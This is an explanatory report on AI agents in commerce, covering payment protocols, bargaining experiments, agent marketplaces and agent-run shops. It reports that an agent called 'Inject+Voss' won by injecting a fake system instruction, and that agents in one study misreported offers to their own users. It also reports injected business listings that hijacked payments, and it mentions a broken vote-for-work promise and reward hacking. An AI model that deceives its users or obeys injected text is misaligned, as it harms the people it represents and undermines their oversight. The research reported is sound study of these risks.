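Card processors' minimum fees rule out the tiny sums that agents might pay one another. The x402 protocol avoids those fees by using stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. It is named after 402, the web's status code for "payment required". When an agent requests data, the seller's server responds with that code, a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet software signs a transfer and resends the request with the transfer attached. The seller, or a service working for it, checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and releases the data.

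The signature proves that whoever controls the wallet's key agreed to pay. It does not identify the principal or show what she wanted, and there is no card issuer to reverse the charge. The two approaches can be combined. Eco describes an extension that Google developed with Coinbase and others to settle AP2 purchases through x402.

Xu proposes protecting the payer with a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money until the other agent submits proof that it has done the work. This can work when a program can check the result, as with a computation, but it is harder when the agent is paying for something like a pleasant hotel stay.

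| Design | What it proves | To whom | Who can stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The buyer, or a provider vouching for her, approved this order or limits that cover it | The shop for the order; the credential provider, network and processor for the payment | Credential provider, network or processor can refuse a mandate or cancel a token |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment fits a one-off allowance for one merchant and one checkout | The merchant's payment processor | The processor refuses payments outside the limits; the merchant and processor handle refunds and chargebacks |
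| Card-network token, as in ChatGPT Wallet | The network issued this card number after the buyer's security check | The network; the shop sees a working card number | The buyer can withhold approval; the network or bank can disable the token; card disputes apply afterwards |
| x402 | The holder of a wallet's key signed a transfer of this amount | The seller | The payer cannot reverse a completed transfer; the seller can send a refund |

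### A family trip for $5,000

A buyer can still end up with the wrong thing when all of these checks succeed. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for at most $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops checked bags without notice. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

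AP2's product-list check does not let one open Checkout Mandate cover several orders, so suppose the family signs one pair of mandates for flights, up to $3,000, and another for the hotel, up to $2,000. The agent spends $2,800 on flights and $1,800 on the hotel, a total of $4,600, and stays within both limits. If the family then pays the airline $60 each way for each of four bags, the extra $480 brings the trip to $5,080, which is $80 more than the two limits combined. AP2's checks don't detect the excess, because the mandates cover only what the agent pays.

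In a dispute, the signed records would mostly help the airline. They could prove that the family, or a provider vouching for them, approved up to $3,000 for flights on that airline, and that the agent with the named key placed the order. They could also prove that the airline offered those tickets without bags for $2,800 and that the processor accepted the payment.

The mandates do not contain the conversation in which the family named the weekend, so the family cannot use them to prove whether the agent misread a clear request or guessed at a vague one. Wagman points out that a signature also cannot prove that the agent acted in the family's interest or was free of outside incentives. Contract law determines whether the family must pay anyway.

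Better mandates would close part of the gap. Wagman wants them to include the user's priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions for checking back, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 lets developers add new limits if they define the data and a test that ordinary code can run. Travel dates, baggage and refund terms would be good candidates, since an airline could put all three in the order it signs. AP2 already has a date limit, but it covers only when the agent pays. The family's wish to be near the beach could become a maximum distance, but only if they thought to ask for one, so even a more detailed mandate would still be an incomplete contract.

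### How far use has got

OpenAI's first attempt at payments, Instant Checkout, did not last. It launched in September 2025 and let people buy without leaving a ChatGPT conversation. Merchants paid a fee, which OpenAI said did not affect product results, although ChatGPT did consider whether a merchant had Instant Checkout enabled when choosing among sellers of the same product (Fortune, 2025). By March 2026, OpenAI had changed course and introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

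ChatGPT Wallet began on a smaller scale. It is open only to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible card, and they use it through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is not taking a cut of purchases for now. The company also says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but these are possible future customers, and the figure does not measure how many purchases agents have paid for.

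When Aviv and colleagues tested AP2, Google's protocol, in 2026, they found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own. Standards work has continued. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, AP2 and a related Mastercard design went to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, in May 2026.

Some large companies do not want agents as customers. According to Constantin, United Airlines said two days before Wallet's launch that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. An agent planning a family's trip in December 2026 might therefore have a way to pay for the flight but be unable to book it.

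### Should a person approve every purchase?

Approval limits the damage an agent can do. The family would probably have noticed the wrong weekend if the airline's order showed the dates. They might have missed that no bags were included, and would have learned about the beach only if they looked up the hotel. A compromised agent would also have to get each bad purchase past a person, instead of spending freely up to a limit.

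Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Such an agent can still save the user an evening of searching for flights, even if approving them takes a minute. The criticism is stronger when the user is unavailable, for example when a fare drops at three in the morning, or when purchases are too small and frequent to be worth reviewing.

A middle course would be for the user to check only the more expensive purchases. Suppose checking an order takes $2 worth of the user's attention, and the agent wastes the whole price on 1 per cent of its purchases. Checking a $15 book would save 15 cents on average, which is not worthwhile, while checking $2,800 of non-refundable flights would save $28. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects to move in this direction, with users eventually handing purchases over entirely within limits on spending,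 categories or time periods. A threshold for each purchase would not be enough, because forty unchecked $15 purchases come to $600. The user would also need a cap on the total, like AP2's budget, and a credential provider or network that sees every payment and can keep a running total.

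## How agents bargain with each other

A spending limit is the most an agent may pay, and a good bargainer pays less. Suppose a shop would sell a washing machine for anything above $500, and the buyer would pay up to $600. Any price in between leaves both better off. The two agents bargain over how to divide the $100 gap, which economists call the surplus.

### Rubinstein's formula

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two perfectly rational bargainers would divide a surplus if they took turns making offers and delay made the surplus worth less to them. He described each bargainer's patience with a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a dollar agreed in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

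Let d1 be the patience of whoever proposes first and d2 the patience of the responder. The proposer only has to offer as much as the responder would get by refusing and making the next offer, allowing for the delay. If the first bargainer keeps a share *x* when proposing, and the second would keep *y* when her turn came, then 1 − *x* = d2·*y*. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives 1 − *y* = d1·*x*. Solving the two equations gives the proposer's share:

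*x* = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

If both have a patience of 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent, a small advantage for going first. If the proposer's patience is 0.99 and the responder's is 0.9, the proposer gets about 92 per cent. A buyer in that position would pay about $508 for the washing machine. The price depends on how much each would lose by waiting, but they agree in the first round because both can work out what a refusal would lead to.

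The formula assumes that both sides know the surplus and each other's patience. A real buyer doesn't know the shop's lowest price, and may refuse an offer just to find out how low the shop will go.

### What patience means for software

A buyer without a washing machine pays for the launderette while she waits for a deal. Her agent can complete a round of bargaining in seconds, using little computing. In theory, her urgency still matters when rounds are this short, because the split depends on the ratio between the two sides' losses from delay. Even if a deal one round later is worth 99.9 per cent of its present value to the proposer and 99 per cent to the responder, the proposer gets 91 per cent of the gains.

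Computing costs a fixed sum per round rather than a fraction of the prize. Rubinstein solved this case too, and found that the side with the lower cost takes nearly everything, even if the costs differ by a hundredth of a cent. Real agents seem unlikely to divide $100 this way.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, treat an agent's patience as a setting that the principal chooses. They call the number in the agent's instructions "strategic patience" and the principal's real cost of delay "economic patience". In 9,840 negotiations, agents built on nine models bargained over supply contracts, and in most of them both agents knew both patience settings. When the seller's patience was 0.9 and the buyer's 0.4, the buyer's predicted share of the surplus was 13 per cent, but buyers averaged 40 per cent. With those settings reversed, the predicted share was 91 per cent and the average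 was 71. Greater patience won a larger share, as theory predicts, but the splits were closer to even than predicted. The main experiment's design explained only 15 per cent of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained portion.

A principal who states their patience as a number in an agent's prompt might exaggerate it. Liang and Xu tested settings of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for principals whose true patience was 0.9. For sellers, the true figure worked best on average with all nine models. Buyers did better with a lower figure on five of the nine, contrary to Rubinstein's theory. Some of that gain may be luck, because Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results.

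### Sending a tougher bargainer

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a person can gain by having someone with different incentives bargain for them. Hadfield and Koh note that the ideal delegate is usually less desperate for a deal than the principal. For example, if a shop believes that a buyer's agent will walk away above $510, it does better to accept $510 than to lose the sale. Finding a suitably stubborn human takes some effort, but a principal can, in theory, choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely.

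The other side can do the same. Hadfield and Koh propose studying this as a "preference selection game", in which people choose their agents' preferences before the agents bargain. Suppose each side can send a moderate agent or a tough one that insists on $90 of the $100.

| | Shop sends a moderate agent | Shop sends a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer sends a moderate agent | $50 each | Buyer $10, shop $90 |
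| Buyer sends a tough agent | Buyer $90, shop $10 | No deal |

Each side does better to send a tough agent if the other sends a moderate one, but a moderate agent if the other sends a tough one, since $10 is better than nothing. If both sides choose at the same time and with the same odds, the only stable outcome is for each to send a tough agent 80 per cent of the time. Then 64 per cent of deals fail, and each side gains $18 on average, instead of the $50 it would gain if both sent moderate agents. But Hadfield and Koh describe this race to the bottom only as a danger. If the buyer could prove in advance that her agent was tough, the shop would send a moderate one and the sale would go through.

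A buyer's agent cannot easily prove its limit, because the shop cannot see its prompt and any agent can claim that its limit is $510. Hadfield and Koh discuss research on agents that can read each other's source code. Such an agent could commit to splitting evenly with any agent that makes the same commitment. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) also model the design of agents as a strategic game whose outcome can be bad for everyone, and they argue for mediators to realign the incentives.

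### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for employees' belongings in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Their answers became the agents' instructions, and everyone received a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled in plain language on Slack, a workplace chat service, and closed deals without consulting anyone.

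Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and the participants did not know which until they had completed a survey. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then met to swap the goods.

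For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with, so some of the price gap may come from finding more eager partners rather than haggling better.

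The participants hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. An average near the middle could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but the participants' rankings of the four markets were also inconclusive. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. Participants could compare their results from all four markets, which a real customer could not do.

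Some participants asked their agents to bargain aggressively. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices. It also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. The buyer result is only weak evidence of no effect, because Anthropic's published statistics imply a margin of error of almost $4 either way, more than the whole benefit of buying through Opus. Participants also chose their own instructions, so the comparison was not randomised.

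The sample was small and unusual. The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded mostly cheap belongings with colleagues they would see again, using money from their employer. None of them were professional sellers, and every agent came from the same developer.

### Does the stronger model win?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that weaker models got worse deals in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. They paired nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, in every combination of buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, the buyer had a budget, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Compared with sales in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, buyers with weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and sellers with weaker models took in 7 to 14 per cent less revenue. After wholesale costs, those sellers' profits fell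 by a larger percentage. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates these percentages.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's in these simulations, whereas in Project Deal the two effects were nearly equal. The difference may arise because only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and a capable model can make more use of that information.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a generous budget made agents bargain less hard. The average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across budget levels. Some agents told the seller their budget and then agreed to pay more than the list price. Others ignored the budget. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent committed to paying $900.

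Newer models make fewer such blunders. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19 per cent of negotiations, while the three flagship models never did. GPT-5.2 also bargained better than GPT-5-mini, a smaller and weaker model from the same developer. GPT-5.2 kept 65 per cent of the surplus when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept 48 per cent when the roles were reversed.

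That ranking did not hold between models from different developers. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, kept just 27 per cent when selling to the other two flagships, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 per cent. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four models with human negotiators, found that better models did not bargain better. General ability is therefore an unreliable guide to bargaining ability. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, statistical agents built for the task gained more surplus than either people or language models, although the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

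### Do instructions matter?

Project Deal suggests that the choice of model matters much more than how the user asks the agent to bargain. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and varied the instructions. They ran a competition in which 278 people wrote prompts, and agents using those prompts carried out 180,098 negotiations over furniture, rental contracts and jobs.

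A language model scored each prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though in some negotiations they got less from those deals. Dominant agents got more from each deal but failed to agree more often. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics. Other agents routinely walked away from it. The preference selection game predicts this loss when both sides are tough, though here one tough side was often enough. "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport and using what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. Warm prompts may have been better written in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of warmth. Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth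 may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", cheated by sending its opponent a fake system instruction to list its opening, middle and final offers, with a promise that the answer would stay hidden. Once Inject+Voss knew the final offer, it could press for that price. A human bargainer would be unlikely to fall for this.

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), had people write instructions for both buying and selling agents. Who wrote the instructions affected the outcome as much as shared information or code did, and often more. Outcomes varied at least as widely as when people negotiated for themselves. According to notes from a talk on the paper, the participants bargained over cars. Poor prompts only set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while good ones gave the agent a rich set of instructions.

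Users can also help their agents during a negotiation. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, with another language model playing the user. Agents that could consult a user got payouts 13.7 per cent higher on average than agents that started with a written description of the same preferences. Consulting the user only at the start gave about half of that gain, and a user who just replied "I'll leave it to you" gave none. The gain came from games about price or a simple split. Having a user to consult made no significant difference in two games that required trading several items.

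Having a user also made the agents behave worse. They misled or improperly pressured the other side about twice as often, and did the same to their own user in 14.3 per cent of games. One agent reported an offer of $52 when it was actually $48. This conduct was not associated with better payouts, and it also occurred with the passive user. It weakens the case for having a person approve each deal, because the person may be relying on an inaccurate account from the agent.

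The results differ from Project Deal's partly because the researchers varied different things. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in the same way, which probably evened out differences in skill at writing prompts. Anthropic's null result also covers only instructions to bargain aggressively. An asking price is an instruction too, and sellers who named higher ones did get more. On present evidence, users gain little by telling an agent to be tough, but they can gain a lot by telling it what they want and what their limits are.

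### Would better agents widen inequality?

Anthropic raises the possibility that unequal agents could reinforce existing inequalities. Its data show that a better model can get better terms, and that the people who get worse terms may not notice. But Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the experiment could not test whether richer people get better ones.

Better agents might widen the gap between households that spend more and everyone else, because an agent's subscription costs the same however much its user spends. Suppose a better agent costs an extra $20 a month. If it saves 2 per cent, about what the weaker buyers lost in Zhu and colleagues' study, it pays for itself only for someone who spends more than $1,000 a month at negotiable prices. With the 12 per cent figure from Project Deal, the threshold is about $167. Households that spend more would therefore have more reason to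 pay for the better agent.

That gap will last only if cheap agents stay worse at bargaining than expensive ones. They may catch up, or become good enough that the remaining difference is worth very little. The gap matters only where prices are negotiable, as they often are for cars, houses and wages but seldom in a supermarket. Competition also limits the damage. If another shop lists the same washing machine at $510, even a weak agent can find it without haggling.

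Some of the evidence points the other way. The agents that bargained less hard when they had large budgets would cost rich users more than poor ones, unless users hid their budgets from them. Even a weak agent may help someone who hates haggling and now pays the asking price. *Agentic Interactions* gives little support to the hope that agents will even out results in general. But it found that some differences linked to gender and personality reversed when agents did the bargaining, so agents may change who loses as well as how much they lose.

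The larger gap may be between households and firms. Zhu and colleagues imagine shoppers with small models on their phones facing merchants with powerful models in the cloud. A merchant can spread the cost of a better agent over thousands of sales and measure which agent earns more, while a shopper who buys one car has only one price by which to judge an agent.

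## How marketplaces match agents and allocate work

Agents must find each other before they can bargain. In Project Deal, they did this by reading one another's posts on Slack, which worked for a market of 69 colleagues but would not work for a million strangers. A larger marketplace needs rules for which agents see which offers, who gets each job, and who judges the result.

### An auction for work

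Yang and colleagues designed Agent Exchange, their proposed auction platform, for jobs that may need several agents. It would work like this:

1. A user asks for a plan to enter Southeast Asia's renewable energy market. Software turns the request into a structured task with an objective, a $15 budget, a two-hour deadline and a target quality of 0.95 out of 1.
2. The exchange sends the task to "hubs", each of which manages a group of agents.
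3. Interested hubs bid, stating their price, completion time, expected quality and risk.
4. The exchange combines these into one score for each bid and picks the highest.
5. The winning hub divides the job among its agents, sometimes through a second auction.
6. The user receives the plan, and the agents share the payment according to what each contributed.

If too few hubs are available, the exchange skips the auction and assigns the job at a standard price based on past deals.

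The model is online advertising, where the highest bidder typically wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose showing an advert to one viewer is worth 5 cents to one advertiser, 4 to another and 2 to a third. If all three bid those amounts, the first wins and pays 4 cents. It would still have paid 4 cents if it had bid 4.5. If it had bid 3, it would have lost the chance to pay 4 cents for something worth 5. Each advertiser can therefore bid what the advert is worth to it without guessing what the others will bid.

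Agent Exchange applies this rule to scores instead of prices. Suppose a perfect plan is worth $15 to the user, and a bid's score is $15 times the promised quality, minus the price.

| Hub | Promised quality | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | $6 | 8.25 |
| B | 0.80 | $5 | 7.00 |
| C | 0.60 | $3 | 6.00 |

Hub A wins. Under one version of the second-price rule, it receives $7.25, the price at which its score would equal B's. The user gets a plan worth $14.25, for a net gain of $7.

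The analogy with advertising fails because the winner still has to do the work, and nobody knows its quality until it is done. If B falsely promises a quality of 1.00, its score rises to 10, and it wins and is paid $6.75. Its plan is worth only $12 to the user, who comes out $5.25 ahead. Under the second-price rule, agents still have a reason to lie about quality, though not about price.

Yang and colleagues suggest checking hubs' claims against test results, reviews by other agents and past performance. Their simulation assumed that every agent reported honestly, and even then the auction hardly helped. Average quality was 0.934 with the auction, 0.929 with random assignment and 0.939 with two simpler rules. Nine of the ten agents had success rates above 98 per cent, so there was probably little to gain from choosing carefully among them.

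The paper suggests dividing the payment by Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over every order in which the team could have assembled. Suppose a researcher alone would produce work worth $4, a writer alone $2, and the two together $10. The researcher adds $4 if it joins first and $8 if it joins second, an average of $6. The writer adds $2 or $6, an average of $4, so the researcher gets 60% of the payment and the writer 40%. With ten agents there are 3.6 million orders, so the exchange would have to sample them. It would also have to estimate what teams that never existed would have produced.

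A marketplace could instead wait for the answer and pay according to its quality. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses markets in which models bid to answer each prompt, the winner pays its own bid, and its reward depends on how good the answer is. In simulations, this auction often lost much less value than worst-case theory allows. The theoretical guarantee also improves when the models are close in ability. But someone must still be able to tell a good answer from a bad one to set the reward.

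### Agents that hire one another

In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), a testbed first released in April, agents judged the work they paid for. The market had 25 agents built on five models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent received tasks, such as editing documents or analysing data, and had to hire another agent to do them. Contractors sent sealed bids with a price and a plan. The hiring agent owed at least half of the winning bid and decided how much of the rest to pay after inspecting the work. It never saw the benchmark score that measured the work's quality.

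When agents traded tasks, each completed task produced 1.58 times as much surplus (quality-adjusted value minus computing costs) as when agents did their own tasks. Hiring agents could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored above zero and below half marks, payment was only weakly related to quality, with a correlation of 0.16. Of the work that scored at least half marks, 14 per cent earned less than 95 per cent of the agreed price.

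The market also had transaction costs of the kind Coase described, in this case the computing needed to bid, choose a contractor and judge the work. These costs were the same however small the job, and a contract for a single task could not cover them, so Liu and colleagues had to bundle ten similar tasks into each contract. They also set rewards at no less than five times a task's typical cost, which means a market with thinner margins might need larger bundles.

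When the rules let agents see which model their trading partners used, they traded much less with other model families, and neither quality nor wealth improved. Replacing the poorest agents six times as fast, which made competition harsher, reduced both quality and wealth. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not reliably reduce underpayment. The natural next experiment would be to have a third party settle payments, which the testbed allows.

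### Who hands out the work

Liu and colleagues told their agents to trade, but in *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang tested whether agents would start trading on their own. They placed six agents, built on GPT or DeepSeek models, in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent lost some "energy" every day and dropped out when it had none left. The agents could send messages, transfer energy and elect a leader, but nobody told them what strategy to follow.

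Zhang and Shang first ran one world with no paid work, where the agents sent 83 messages and transferred nothing. They then ran 12 worlds with three paid cybersecurity puzzles a day, and agents in ten of them made a total of 86 transfers. Thirty of those transfers kept an agent running when it could not otherwise have paid its next daily charge. Some agents made loans, and others traded votes for work. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, did not give that agent the puzzle, and later admitted breaking the promise.

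In half of these 12 worlds, the elected leader assigned the puzzles. In the other half, software assigned them at random and the leader had only a title. Leaders who assigned puzzles increased inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they also left fewer days' work unassigned, and agents went for shorter stretches without work. In a further test where running out of energy no longer mattered, transfers fell to one, from 41 in the matching worlds, but agents still promised work in exchange for votes.

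The models' training data presumably covered loans and elections, so the study does not show that agents would invent them. The result about leaders is more useful for market design, because the operator of an exchange that assigns scarce work would hold the same kind of power as those leaders, whatever the agents say to one another.

### When the first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a consumer market. Assistant agents looked for Mexican meals or building contractors for customers, and service agents replied on behalf of businesses. An assistant could search, send messages and pay for an offer. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. A purchase satisfied a customer only if it included everything the customer wanted, such as crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. The researchers measured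 welfare as the value of satisfied requests minus the prices paid.

The models, from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. When the marketplace gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary search, the commercial models still did better than picking the cheapest business with the right menu without checking for outdoor seating.

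When the list of results grew from three businesses to a hundred, welfare fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini contacted them all, but this did not help.

The assistants' tendency to accept the first offer that arrived likely contributed. They chose it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage at 10 to 30 times. The tendency was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, taking the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. In such a market, a restaurant gains more by responding faster than by improving its food.

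They also let businesses cheat. Some listings invented awards or customer reviews, and others contained prompt injections, text written to look like an instruction to the agent. One falsely announced an E. coli outbreak at a rival. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that used prompt injection.

Later evidence on order is mixed. Buecheler and colleagues still found a strong bias towards the first option in 2026, though mostly with older models. Most of the models Kireyev tested did not simply pick the first hotel listed, but they saw all the hotels at once, so the test cannot show whether newer models would wait for a second offer. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding offers for ten seconds and releasing them together, as in a sealed-bid auction.

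### When asking costs almost nothing

Agents can also send too many offers for anyone to read. Suppose a tailored job application takes $20 worth of an applicant's time, and getting the job would be worth $5,000 to her. Applying makes sense if her chance of getting the job is better than 1 in 250. If an agent can write the application for five cents, that threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. An employer who spends five minutes on each application needs 83 hours to read a thousand, and no applicant has any reason to consider that time. Economists call this congestion. Sellers face it too when every buyer's agent asks every seller for a quote.

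Shahidi and colleagues cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, which found that algorithmic help with writing applications raised applicants' chances of being hired. Each applicant therefore has a reason to use it. For the effect on employers, Shahidi and colleagues cite work by Wiles and Horton and a *New York Times* report on firms overwhelmed by AI-generated résumés. The benefit to one applicant does not extend to all of them, because better applications do not create more jobs.

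The letters also no longer show that an applicant wants this job in particular, as they did when an application took an evening to write. An employer could have an agent read them, which would save the 83 hours but would not restore that information.

Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to curb such actions with fees or limits. If screening an application costs the employer $2, a $2 fee makes the applicant take that cost into account. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets sites charge agents for visits. But fees are hardest on applicants with little money. A platform could instead give everyone five "top choice" marks a month, which would be useful signals because they are scarce. Such limits require some check on identity, so that one person cannot open a hundred accounts.

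### Matching without a race

Agents may also make better market designs practical. Shahidi and colleagues' main example is deferred acceptance, which Gale and Shapley published in 1962. Suppose three buyers each need a plumber on Saturday, each plumber can take one job, and prices are fixed. Each buyer ranks the plumbers, and each plumber ranks the buyers.

| Buyer | Ranking of plumbers | Plumber | Ranking of buyers |
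|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Reed, Shaw, Tate | Reed | Cara, Ben, Ana |
| Ben | Reed, Tate, Shaw | Shaw | Ana, Cara, Ben |
| Cara | Shaw, Reed, Tate | Tate | Ana, Ben, Cara |

1. Ana and Ben ask Reed, and Cara asks Shaw. Reed provisionally keeps Ben and turns Ana down. Shaw keeps Cara.
2. Ana asks Shaw, who prefers her and drops Cara.
3. Cara asks Reed, who prefers her and drops Ben.
4. Ben asks Tate, who is free. Nobody has been left out, so the matches become final.

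Ana gets Shaw, Ben gets Tate and Cara gets Reed. This result is stable, meaning that no buyer and plumber would both prefer each other to their matches. If the plumbers had committed to the best request in the first round, Cara would have got Shaw and Ana would have got Tate. Ana and Shaw would then both have wanted to break their agreements. The buyers, who make the requests, cannot gain by lying about their rankings, but a plumber sometimes can.

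People rarely use the method in large markets because ranking every option, such as a thousand plumbers, is too tedious. An agent could produce the ranking from a paragraph about what its user wants, or from the house listings the user spends time on. But the match is stable only with respect to the rankings the agents submit, which may differ from their users' actual preferences. In Liang's model of AI clones, small errors across many attributes can make such a ranking nearly worthless.

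Another design lets people ask awkward questions safely. A job seeker may avoid asking about maternity leave because the employer would infer something from the question. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question, and each agent passes on only the answers its user needs, neither side can infer anything from what the other's agent asks.

### Auctions with equal budgets

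No ranking method can give every buyer the same scarce item. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulation in which shopping agents competed for ten pairs of headphones, each a different model. The allocation method failed its own feasibility check when all the shoppers had mainstream tastes, but it reached 99.1 per cent of the highest possible total benefit when four of them had contrary tastes instead.

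When users want the same things, an ordinary auction favours whoever has the most money. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as computing time or access to data. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

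Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each. A night of computing is worth 70 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben, and access to a medical database is worth 30 to Ana and 60 to Ben. If they bid those amounts and winners pay their bids, Ana gets the computing and keeps 30 credits, while Ben gets the database and keeps 40. Each values their own purchase and remaining credits at 100 in total and the other's at 70, so neither envies the other.

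Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections themselves. A more capable agent may bid better with the same budget, people without agents get nothing, and a fair division can produce less total benefit than an unfair one. Equal budgets also ignore unequal needs. Ben, for example, may want the database because he is ill. And if users can sell credits for dollars, the rich can buy more credits and regain their advantage.

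Equal budgets also require a decision about who counts as a participant, which is harder when software can be copied. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) compares three rules for copied agents on the same 64 tasks. The technical record was identical each time, but the market had 40 participants when each copy counted as a new supplier or as a successor, and 24 when copies counted only as licensed capacity. If every participant received an equal budget, someone could double their money under the first two rules by copying their agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying certain allocations to proof that a unique human is behind the account.

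### Mission economies

Tomašev and colleagues also want markets that direct agents towards public goals such as slowing climate change, an idea they draw from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. In such a "mission economy", a democratic process would choose the goal and agents would earn a virtual currency for progress towards it. If one agent designed a better battery using a second agent's data and a third's simulator, all three would share the reward.

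Earlier mission-based policies have drawn criticism, and many have yet to deliver. Officials may reduce a complicated problem to a simple target, favour particular industries, or overlook what people are already doing on their own. Success at one goal can also harm another, for instance if an environmental mission slows growth in poorer countries. Agents add the risk of reward hacking, in which they collect the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

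Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because programs can enforce the rules and the currency can provide the incentives. Diagon gives some reason to doubt this, since its agents underpaid for good work even when told to be honest. The proposal is most convincing where the result is easy to measure. One suggested pilot is a university campus's electricity grid, where meters would show whether the agents saved power.

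## What happens when an agent runs a whole business

A shop's bank balance is easy to check, but to make it grow, an agent has to choose stock, bargain with suppliers, set prices and handle complaints for months. A mistake in one of these jobs can wipe out the gains from the others. Much of the public evidence on how well agents do this comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run.

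### The parts of an agent-run shop

In Andon Labs' businesses, a lead agent makes the main decisions and passes work to sub-agents that handle buying, customer messages and deliveries, according to Fortune (2026). The agents also need a budget, a way to pay, and ways to reach people, such as email, a phone line and Slack.

Agents need written records of stock, cash and customers too, because months of orders and messages are more text than a language model can work from at once. If an agent doesn't look up a rule in its notes, it acts as though the rule did not exist.

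People do the physical work, such as filling shelves and making coffee.

### Project Vend's first shop

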